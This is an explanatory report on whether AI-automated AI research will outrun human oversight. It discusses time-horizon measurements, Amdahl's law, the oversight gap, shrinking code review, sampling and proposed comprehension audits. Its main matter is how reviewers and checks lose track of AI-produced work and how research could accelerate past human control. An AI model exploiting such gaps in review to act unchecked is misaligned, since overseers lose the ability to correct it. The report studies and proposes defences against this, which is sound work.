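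The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so the improvement could come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. If researchers gave their agents only those two kinds of work, with one monitoring job for every four coding jobs, the overall success rate would be 36%. If they then learned what the agents were good at and switched to three monitoring jobs for every two coding jobs, the rate would rise to 57% with no change in the model. The changing mix could also hide some of the models' improvement, because OpenAI found that its researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on.

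The 25% and Claude's 52x speedup both involve making a model's code run well. They come from different companies and models, but the difference in tasks probably explains more of the contrast. Anthropic's exercise is to speed up a small, timed program. Inference code is part of a large system, where a change that works in isolation can break something elsewhere. Even "building" is therefore too broad a category for anyone to call AI superhuman at it.

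OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. The figure for software engineers would be 100% at the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone.

Fewer interventions count as progress in these measurements, and they are progress in productivity. But people also see what the agent is doing when they intervene, so an agent that no longer needs help gets less scrutiny unless someone sets time aside to check it.

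### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives its probability of success at any task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes, but it would fail such tasks half the time.

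How often a model fails matters as much as its horizon to anyone who has to check its work. In early 2026 the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. Around the same time, Chan and colleagues noted that the most advanced model reached 80% success only on tasks of an hour and ten minutes. If both figures describe models of about the same ability, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and the model would still complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its usefulness would therefore decline gradually as tasks get longer, and even on tasks of about an hour, a reviewer would have to find the one result in five that is wrong.

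*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that the companies' unreleased models are stronger still, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

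Measuring such models is becoming difficult, partly because METR is running out of tasks that they fail. METR (2026) reported in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. Without failures, METR cannot tell at what task length a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Longer tasks solve the problem for a while, but they are expensive because people have to do them too, so that METR knows how long they take. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work. At the current pace, the horizon grows from 27 hours to 32 in about a month.

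The other difficulty is that people keep their advantage mainly in work that no program can score. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its own researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did see improvement on hard-to-score tasks, however. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

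The models' failure at designing evaluations matters for oversight because a company that automated its research with models like these would have a lot of help building the next system but little help deciding how to test it.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they allocate their computing power, and how well people oversee the AI agents. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude generates.

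That is a very fast rise, even if the ratings are somewhat generous. But weighting by time counts an hour spent planning next year's research the same as an hour of debugging. If choosing research directions takes 5% of the hours, Claude could lead 95% of the work while people still chose every direction.

Between August and October 2026, METR studied the same question inside Anthropic by examining internal data and unreleased models' scores and interviewing staff. In Globaia's summary, METR concluded that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the parts of model training that matter most, although the researchers describe "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to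 take much of this on trust.

Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Todd's projection follows from the data if the last tasks are as easy to automate as the early ones were. Researchers disagree about whether they will be, mostly because of differing views about research taste.

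### Is research taste one more skill?

Anthropic says that more data and computing power might not supply the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, progress would depend on a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models. But AI systems once could not explain why a joke is funny or solve linguistic riddles, and they later learned to do both. Anthropic thinks this judgment might follow the same pattern.

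The comparison with jokes makes research taste look easier to learn than it is. The internet is full of people explaining jokes, and almost anyone can tell whether an explanation works. Research taste leaves a thinner record, because papers mostly report what succeeded and include little about the ideas researchers dropped. This may be changing, because researchers who work through agents leave logs of everything they try, including wrong turns. Anthropic found its 129 detours in such logs.

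How near AI is to superhuman research ability depends a lot on whether developers can find a training signal for research taste. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success or when the result takes a long time to arrive. Choosing a new research direction has both problems. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

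Some research judgments, however, can be checked quickly. A researcher can find out within an hour whether a bug is in the data or the code. It may take days to find out which of two ideas does better on a benchmark, and Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems sometimes predicted this better than human experts. It can take years to find out whether it was right to commit a whole laboratory to a new kind of network, and the entire field has only a handful of examples to learn from. Training could plausibly teach AI systems the kinds of judgment that can be checked quickly, but nobody has yet shown that it can teach the kind that takes years to check.

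The same reasoning suggests that AI will acquire taste in capabilities research, where benchmarks provide quick scores, before it acquires taste in alignment research. If so, AI systems would become good at choosing research that makes their successors more capable while they were still poor at choosing research that tests whether those successors are safe.

OpenAI's researchers are divided too, judging by The Rundown AI's account of the interviews in the November report. They criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

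Anthropic also replies that taste may matter less than researchers like to think. Paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Running many cheap experiments can also substitute for good judgment. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in twenty of an agent's. If the agent tests ten ideas in the time the researcher takes to test one, it finds two and a half times as many good ones. But a company can afford ten times as many experiments only when they are small, not when each one is a full training run.

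If AI research advanced in this way, the agents' poor research taste would not protect oversight. Reviewers would receive ten times as many results, and a smaller share would be worth reading.

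## Whether automated research would move too fast to follow

The argument's second premise is that using AI to build better AI would make research much faster. A company that uses its best model for research gets a better model, which it can then use to develop the next one. If the new model is also a better researcher, the next round takes less time, and so may the round after that. Chan and colleagues add that a company could run many copies at once, day and night, for as long as it had the chips. Sceptics reply that AI cannot yet do every part of the work, and that experiments take time no matter who designs them.

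The speed of the loop matters because people don't correct mistakes faster just because research speeds up. Suppose a company trains a new generation of models once a year and takes three months to notice, understand and fix a flaw in its training process. The flaw then lasts for a quarter of a generation. If research ran ten times as fast and the fix still took three months, the company would go through two and a half generations in that time, and the flawed model might have helped to train two successors. AI could speed up the fix too, but people would probably still take as long to agree that something is wrong.

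Governments are slower still, and Chan and colleagues point out that it already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and decide how to respond. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, lists the risk that AI progress could outpace the response time of human oversight and governance. Faster research could also widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it has released, so outsiders would be looking at old systems.

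### What Amdahl's law allows

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it *s* times as fast, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI took over 90 days' worth of work in a 100-day research project and did it 50 times as fast, that work would take 1.8 days. The other 10 days of work would take as long as before, so the project would last 11.8 days, an overall speedup of about 8.5 times. Even an infinitely fast AI could only shorten the project to 10 days. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do the last few tasks. If it took over 99 days' worth of work at the same speed, the overall speedup would be about 34 times.

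The formula also shows why a large gain in one activity can produce only a modest gain overall. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code as in early 2023. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of research time and now takes an eighth as long. Research would be about 36% faster, or less if the extra lines are less useful than the old ones.

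Sceptics find Amdahl's law reassuring because it implies that people would stay involved, but those people would not necessarily spend their time on oversight. In the example, the 10 days that AI cannot shorten now make up 85% of the project. If people spend those days on their own research, they have no more time for checking than before, but 8.5 times as many projects to check.

If they spend them on checking, the company has a new reason to cut back on checking. Before automation, halving the checking would have saved 5 days in 100, which few managers would think worth the risk. After automation, it saves 5 days in 11.8 and raises the speedup from 8.5 times to almost 15. So the law's limit on speed holds only while the company keeps its reviewers, and the better the AI gets, the more speed the company gives up by keeping them.

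### When progress speeds itself up

Amdahl's law applies to an AI with fixed abilities, but in the feedback loop those abilities keep changing, and so does the share of the work that AI can do. Whether the loop accelerates without new chips depends on how much each round of research improves the software.

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *R* be all the research effort so far, and let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when *R* doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to *R* raised to the power *r*. With a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, so each doubling of *R* takes a time proportional to *R* raised to the power 1 − *r*.

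Whether research speeds up depends on whether *r* is above 1. Suppose the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months. If *r* is exactly 1, the next doubling requires twice as much work, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes another 12 months. If *r* is 1.2, the workforce grows faster than the work, and the next two doublings take about ten and a half months and then nine. If *r* is 0.8, they take nearly 14 months and then nearly 16. In that case, research continues but keeps slowing down unless the company buys more chips.

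Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. Researchers infer it by comparing how much software improved in the past with how much research effort grew, and both are hard to measure. If efficiency rose eightfold over some period while cumulative effort rose sixfold, *r* is about 1.16, but if effort rose tenfold, *r* is about 0.9. A disagreement over how to count researchers is therefore enough to change the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the improvement attributed to more researchers may have come from bigger experiments. *r* may also change over time, since people (and presumably AIs) tend to find the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues describe the empirical evidence for a runaway loop as limited, though they think at least some speedup is plausible.

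### Waiting for experiments

The calculation above also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, responded to Anthropic's 2026 writing on self-improvement by saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stood in the way. AI researchers learn which ideas work mainly by training models, which takes chips and time, so even a million fast researchers sharing one stock of chips would have to wait for results.

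In the earlier example, a team wants to know whether failed attempts in the training data help a model with long proofs. If a person needs two days to write the code and the training run takes ten, the experiment lasts 12 days. An AI that wrote the code instantly would cut this to ten days, making the experiment 1.2 times as fast. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, so each copy leaves slightly less computing power for experiments.

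*AI 2027* accepts much of this, which is why its many copies of a superhuman coder speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold in March. By September the speedup is about fiftyfold, but the number of copies has risen only by half. Most of the gain therefore has to come from better and faster AI researchers, who get more out of each experiment.

By Amdahl's law, the scenario's speedup of 50 is possible only if everything that AI cannot shorten took less than 2% of the original time. In the example, waiting for the training run took 83% of that time. The AI would therefore have to shorten the waiting itself, by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping hopeless runs early, or predicting results well enough to skip many experiments. Good human researchers already do all of these things, and a better researcher could do more of them. But small models do not always behave like large ones, and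 nobody knows how far an AI could get without running the large experiment. A speedup of five or ten seems much easier to defend than one of 50.

Waiting for an experiment to finish delays its result and gives people time to review it, but doesn't reduce the number of experiments they have to review. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments at once, and each takes ten days. Someone assigned to a single experiment has ten days to read the plan and the code, but 100 experiments finish every day and another 100 start. Meanwhile, the AI researchers can analyse earlier results and prepare the next experiments.

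Reviewers cannot examine the result of a ten-day experiment until it finishes. The AI may then have a follow-up experiment ready within minutes, and any chips reserved for the follow-up sit idle while a person reviews the result. Idle chips are expensive, so somebody will probably ask the reviewer to hurry.

A shortage of chips makes large experiments easier to oversee. A company with enough chips for only 20 large training runs a year could assign a team of people to each, however many ideas its AIs came up with. Oversight would then depend on whether the important decisions were made in those 20 runs. A flaw introduced through thousands of small experiments, each too minor to justify a meeting, might be hard to find by the time the large run began.

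### What Google reports

Google has published the clearest finding against a speedup, although its leaders have made some of the boldest remarks in favour of one. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

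In the same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told a round table on the making of Argon that AI development at the company was accelerating and that models had begun to help build their successors. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese report on the discussion, also quotes Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's self-improvement work on Gemini. Jain wrote that teams refining models after pre-training now requested a share of Argon's time instead of raw chips. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

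These statements conflict less than they seem to. As the coding example showed, AI can do much of one kind of work without speeding up overall progress much. And if improvements become harder to find each year, AI may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu could then be right that AI was a major factor, and the safety report could be right that nothing had sped up. The interview also came several weeks after the report, and things may have changed in between.

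On pace, though, the report deserves more weight because it covered research from end to end, while Brin's evidence was the series of smaller Flash models that came out before Gemini 4. Frequent releases are a poor measure of pace, since a company can divide the same progress into more versions. Jain's remark shows that Argon is useful to the people who build models, but Argon also runs on chips, so the teams have replaced one demand for computing power with another.

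Google says that people still review code changes before the company accepts them. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese account of Kavukcuoglu's interview, reports him saying that Google will not completely withdraw human supervision, to keep systems that surpass people from getting out of control. Google could keep that commitment and still withdraw most of its supervision.

### Why experts disagree about the pace

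In late November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

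The two agreed that the difference was not huge, and that holds for oversight. A company that accepted Erdil's figure would still face a one-in-five chance of losing most of its reaction time within about two years, so it would have reason to prepare for more than the median outcome.

Other forecasts are shorter. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal the system halfway through an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its models going wrong would no longer be free to slow down.

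Patel has largely changed his position. For a year and a half he had argued that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive than their test scores suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he stands by that argument but says he expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he explained that a major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

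AI's progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI can have ideas, but weaker evidence about how fast AI research would move. Mathematicians don't have to train a large model to check a proof, and a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Mathematics therefore involves little of the waiting that takes up most of the time in the long-proofs experiment. The progress does weaken the view that AI cannot do original work at all, a limit many people had counted on as a permanent bottleneck.

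Toner and colleagues tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. At their workshop, participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

One example from the workshop was the trouble models then had using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer and predicts that the trouble will vanish once that software improves.

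The data needed to settle this may not arrive in time. Toner and colleagues divide the work into ascending levels: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warned that evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to get from one level to the next. Another useful measure is how much computing power a company needs to reach a given level of performance as its methods improve. If that amount began to fall much faster as AI took over more of the research, it would count against the slow camp's view. A steady decline would be harder to interpret, for the same reason that Google's steady index is.

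### Whether the outside world sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change for a different reason. In the view they call "AI as Normal Technology", a method that works in a laboratory must still be tested in real use, and that testing sets the pace. A hospital, for example, learns how a diagnostic system fails by using it cautiously on patients, and a more capable AI would not make those patients recover sooner. Similarly, Toner and colleagues report from their workshop that in many fields even the best experts cannot find an answer by reasoning alone and must finish each trial before they can design the next.

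In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

He may well be right about jobs, but his argument offers little reassurance to the people who have to follow the research. AI research is unusual because its products can be put to use in the same labs that develop them. A company can give a new model to its own engineers on the day it finishes training and learn from their complaints by that evening. It doesn't need patients or a regulator's permission, and the users are experts who want the model to work.

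Participants at the workshop disagreed about how easily skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. If AI needed a lot of new data or slow trial and error in each one, automated research would take longer to affect other fields, and Toner and colleagues think this lag could give governments time to act. But they also describe how research could accelerate enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the systems begin to operate outside it. In that case, the lag would protect places like hospitals for a while, but the company's own reviewers would already be behind on the research.

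## When AI produces more research than people can read

The argument's third premise is that automated research will produce more than people have time to check, even if a competent person could understand every item. If a company has 100 researchers and its AI agents write 400 experiment reports a day, each of which takes an hour to check, checking them all would take half of each researcher's working day. At 1,600 reports a day, it would take each researcher 16 hours, even though no single report had become harder to understand.

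In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin and two co-authors expect AI to produce too much research for people to read long before it produces work that experts cannot understand. If they are right, people could lose track of research that they were able to follow.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues describe the problem with three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight a research process needs. Oversight capacity is how much a company could provide with the time, expertise and tools it has. Oversight achieved is how much it actually provides. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

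Suppose a month's research needs 1,000 hours of checking. The staff could provide 700 hours, but they have a deadline and provide only 400. Half of the 600-hour gap exists because the company lacks capacity, and half because it left capacity unused. Hiring more reviewers would help only with the missing capacity. Real demand for checking is harder to measure because people disagree about how much safety is worth how much delay. Chan and colleagues therefore examine whether demand rises or falls and don't estimate its absolute level.

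Automation can raise or lower the demand for oversight, the capacity for it, and the amount achieved. Demand rises when agents produce more code and experiments, or when each decision leads to a bigger jump in capability. It falls if agents make fewer mistakes than people. Capacity grows when agents take over routine work and leave researchers more time, or when AI provides better tools for checking. It shrinks if the company employs fewer researchers as a result. The amount of oversight achieved can fall even when capacity grows, because researchers may spend the time they gain on new capabilities, which creates more to check.

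In the example, suppose agents take over the coding, which frees 500 hours a month and raises capacity to 1,200 hours. Research output triples, and demand rises to 3,000 hours. Even if the staff used all their capacity, the gap would triple from 600 hours to 1,800. It would stay at 600 only if each piece of work needed 40% less checking. That could happen if the agents were reliable enough, but somebody would have to establish their reliability.

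### How long does an agent's work take to check?

In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or 24.8 hours of agent time. If checking the work takes a third as long as the agent ran, each person would have about 8.3 hours of checking per day. That is slightly more than a full working day and leaves no time for choosing the next experiment. At October's rate of 5.7 agent-workdays, checking would take more than 15 hours per day.

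A researcher who limited checking to two hours a day would have had just under five minutes for each hour of agent work in August and about two and a half minutes in October.

The one-third figure is only an assumption, and running time is a poor guide to how much there is to read, just as it is to useful output. An agent that waits six hours for a training run may leave three lines to read. Another might write 3,000 lines of code in ten minutes, which could take a reviewer a day to check. Researchers also throw away much of what their agents produce. Nobody needs to check the code for an abandoned idea unless a bug in it made the idea seem to fail.

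Agent use also varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, while one at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. If the amount to check rises roughly in proportion to spending, the heavy user has to check over ten times as much as the median researcher in the same number of hours.

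### Code review in the AI companies

Most software companies have a second engineer read a change to the code before it takes effect. This practice, called code review, catches mistakes and means that at least two people know what the change does.

The amount of code readily explains the review bottleneck that Anthropic reports. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would now need the entire working day to read eight times as much at the same speed. Some of the extra code may be unnecessary, but reviewers still have to read it.

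In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in their heads. A reviewer would have the same difficulty and, at half an hour per fix, would need over 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read them all. The drop in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but weaker evidence that they didn't break anything else.

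An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change at Anthropic. When the company tested the reviewer on past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. This is a real improvement, because the company's engineers had missed all of these bugs.

The result does not show that Claude could replace the human reviewers, because the sample leaves out every bug that people caught. Suppose the engineers had caught 90 bugs out of 100 and the other ten had caused incidents. Claude would have caught about three of those ten, but the test does not measure how many of the 90 it would have caught. Anthropic also knew about these bugs because a website had malfunctioned. A bug that made a safety test slightly too easy would cause no outage, so it might never get into a sample like this.

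Some people at OpenAI have almost entirely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam, who works on training methods there, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research driven by models. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon and says that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first one wrote. One or one and a half model generations earlier, roon says, people were still reading the code.

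In Chan and colleagues' terms, losing the ability reduces capacity, while losing the will reduces the oversight achieved. These are two people's impressions, and Selsam's statement is a warning about AI that also draws on much else. But both are describing their own working habits, which they are in a good position to know.

Anthropic seems to be moving the same way. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created its coding tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". In Bodkin and colleagues' summary, people on step 3 manage by exception, looking at the work only when something seems wrong. On step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

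It can be reasonable to leave code unread. Most programmers stopped reading machine code decades ago, when compilers began to produce it from more readable languages. Chan and colleagues use compilers to show how automation might improve oversight, since those languages let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. The comparison works less well for today's agents. A compiler translates exact instructions, and its many users would soon notice if it often got them wrong. An agent starts from a loose request and decides whatever the request left out, so someone still has to check whether the researcher would have wanted those decisions.

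### Review comments in open-source projects

Outsiders can't see how carefully the leading companies review their code, but they can see the reviews in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests each quarter, which are proposed changes that others can review and comment on.

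By the end, about 17% of the proposed changes contained traces of AI tools, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024. The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. Its last two rows follow from the study's totals for lines, comments and reviewed changes.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
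| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

People reviewed about the same share of changes as before. AI-assisted changes got somewhat less review, but this difference disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes, so it probably comes from a few very busy projects.

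Comments per line fell by more than half, mostly because the changes got longer. Reviewers made about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the changes became 65% longer, or more than twice as long where there were traces of AI use. Reviewers still opened most changes and commented on them, so they seem more likely to have run short of time than to have stopped caring.

Changes from the bulk accounts, the 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, received less review. These accounts' share of all accepted changes grew from about 5% to 15%. Another person reviewed roughly half of their changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the reviewed share settled at around 40%, so much of the fall came from projects that became active later. Bodkin and colleagues picked the accounts by volume and did not classify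 their changes, some of which may have been routine updates that needed little attention.

Comments are also a rough measure of attention. A reviewer who understands a clear change may leave no comments, and an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems. The line counts include program-generated files that nobody is supposed to read. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some changes in the "no AI detected" column surely contain AI-written code, which might explain why the two columns look so similar.

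Bodkin and colleagues did not measure whether the code got worse, but they cite McIntosh and colleagues (2014), who found that participation in code review predicted how many defects turned up after release. It is unclear whether this still holds when AI writes and partly reviews the code. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI differ from open-source projects in that they can pay people to review code and have more to lose from a mistake, but their staff also use agents far more heavily than these projects appear to.

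### Reviewers out of practice

Some experimental evidence supports Chan and colleagues' worry that researchers who stop doing hands-on work get worse at spotting errors. Bodkin and colleagues report randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it did not make them significantly faster on average.

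The result is worrying because reviewers of AI-written code have to read and debug it. But it concerns people learning something new. An engineer who already knows a system well might still spot a mistake in it after letting agents write the code for months. However, the tools of AI research keep changing, so everyone often has to learn new ones, and new employees may never have worked without AI. In that case, a company's oversight capacity would shrink even if it kept all its reviewers.

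People also used to learn about one another's work by helping with it. OpenAI reports that several of its teams held regular sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance dropped in 2026 as people turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. An employee quoted by Anthropic said such favours created "a little mutual awareness". Asking an agent is faster, and probably the right choice for someone with a broken script. But a colleague fixing the script might also notice that the experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

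### Checking a sample

A company could check a sample of the research its AI produces instead of all of it. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, and factories test a few parts from each batch.

Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of all items. If there is one flaw in the whole output, they have a 5% chance of seeing it. If there are 50 flaws in separate items, the chance of seeing at least one is

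1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

On average, they would find two or three of the 50. If the flaws shared a cause, such as an agent that keeps misreading the same instruction, this would be enough to start a search for the others. Sampling therefore finds common faults but misses rare ones.

Sampling also copes well with growth. Suppose output increases tenfold and reviewers can still check only as many items as before, which is now 0.5% of the total. If faults are as frequent as before, there are now 500 of them, and the chance of seeing at least one is still about 92%. A fixed team of reviewers can therefore monitor the usual error rate however much the agents produce. For common faults, this is a good answer to the third premise.

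The chance that people will find a single serious flaw has fallen from one in 20 to one in 200. A mistake in the program that scores safety tests, for example, could affect the verdict on every model the company builds, yet it would be one item among many thousands.

The 92% is also a best case, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw they look at. It drops to 72% if they recognise only half, or to 5% if all 50 flaws are in the same item.

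Companies can improve on random sampling by concentrating on the important work. For example, people might read everything that affects safety tests or the training of the next model, and sample the rest. This helps a great deal as long as people know in advance which work is important and can read all of it.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which sample people's understanding of the research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The work might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models, and it may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

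The auditors prepare in secret and give the team too little notice to catch up on what it doesn't know. During the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team can use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or suggest answers. For every important question about the design, the behaviour of the code or the reasons for the main decisions, at least one person must have a thorough answer. The team also needs to be familiar with the results and how it analysed them. It does not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field could.

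Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any training run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore score higher than finished ones on tests that were never run on it. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

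After a failure, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has corrected the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Individual employees face no penalty, so that they have less reason to bluff. Bodkin and colleagues hope the mere prospect of an audit will make people check more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified them more and relied less on automated advice.

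The audits are cheap by the standards of an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the work of giving auditors access. If one in ten pieces of work would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. If only one in 20 would fail, 17 audits have just a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Like any random sample, the audits are therefore likely to reveal that a company has lost track of much of its research, but they can easily miss a problem confined to one team.

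The greater burden is the time people would need to understand their work well enough to pass. A researcher whose agents produce more than anyone could read would have to run fewer of them or give them work that needs less checking. This would slow the research to a pace people could follow, which is the purpose of the proposal and also the reason a company racing its competitors might resist it. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits over time, and that auditors who depend on a company for income or access might be reluctant to fail anyone. They would like governments to eventually require audits by accredited outsiders.

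Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. If every team passed a pilot, the staff might understand their work very well or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the results could not settle which. A pilot could still show whether two auditors grade the same team alike and whether the meetings can take place on time.

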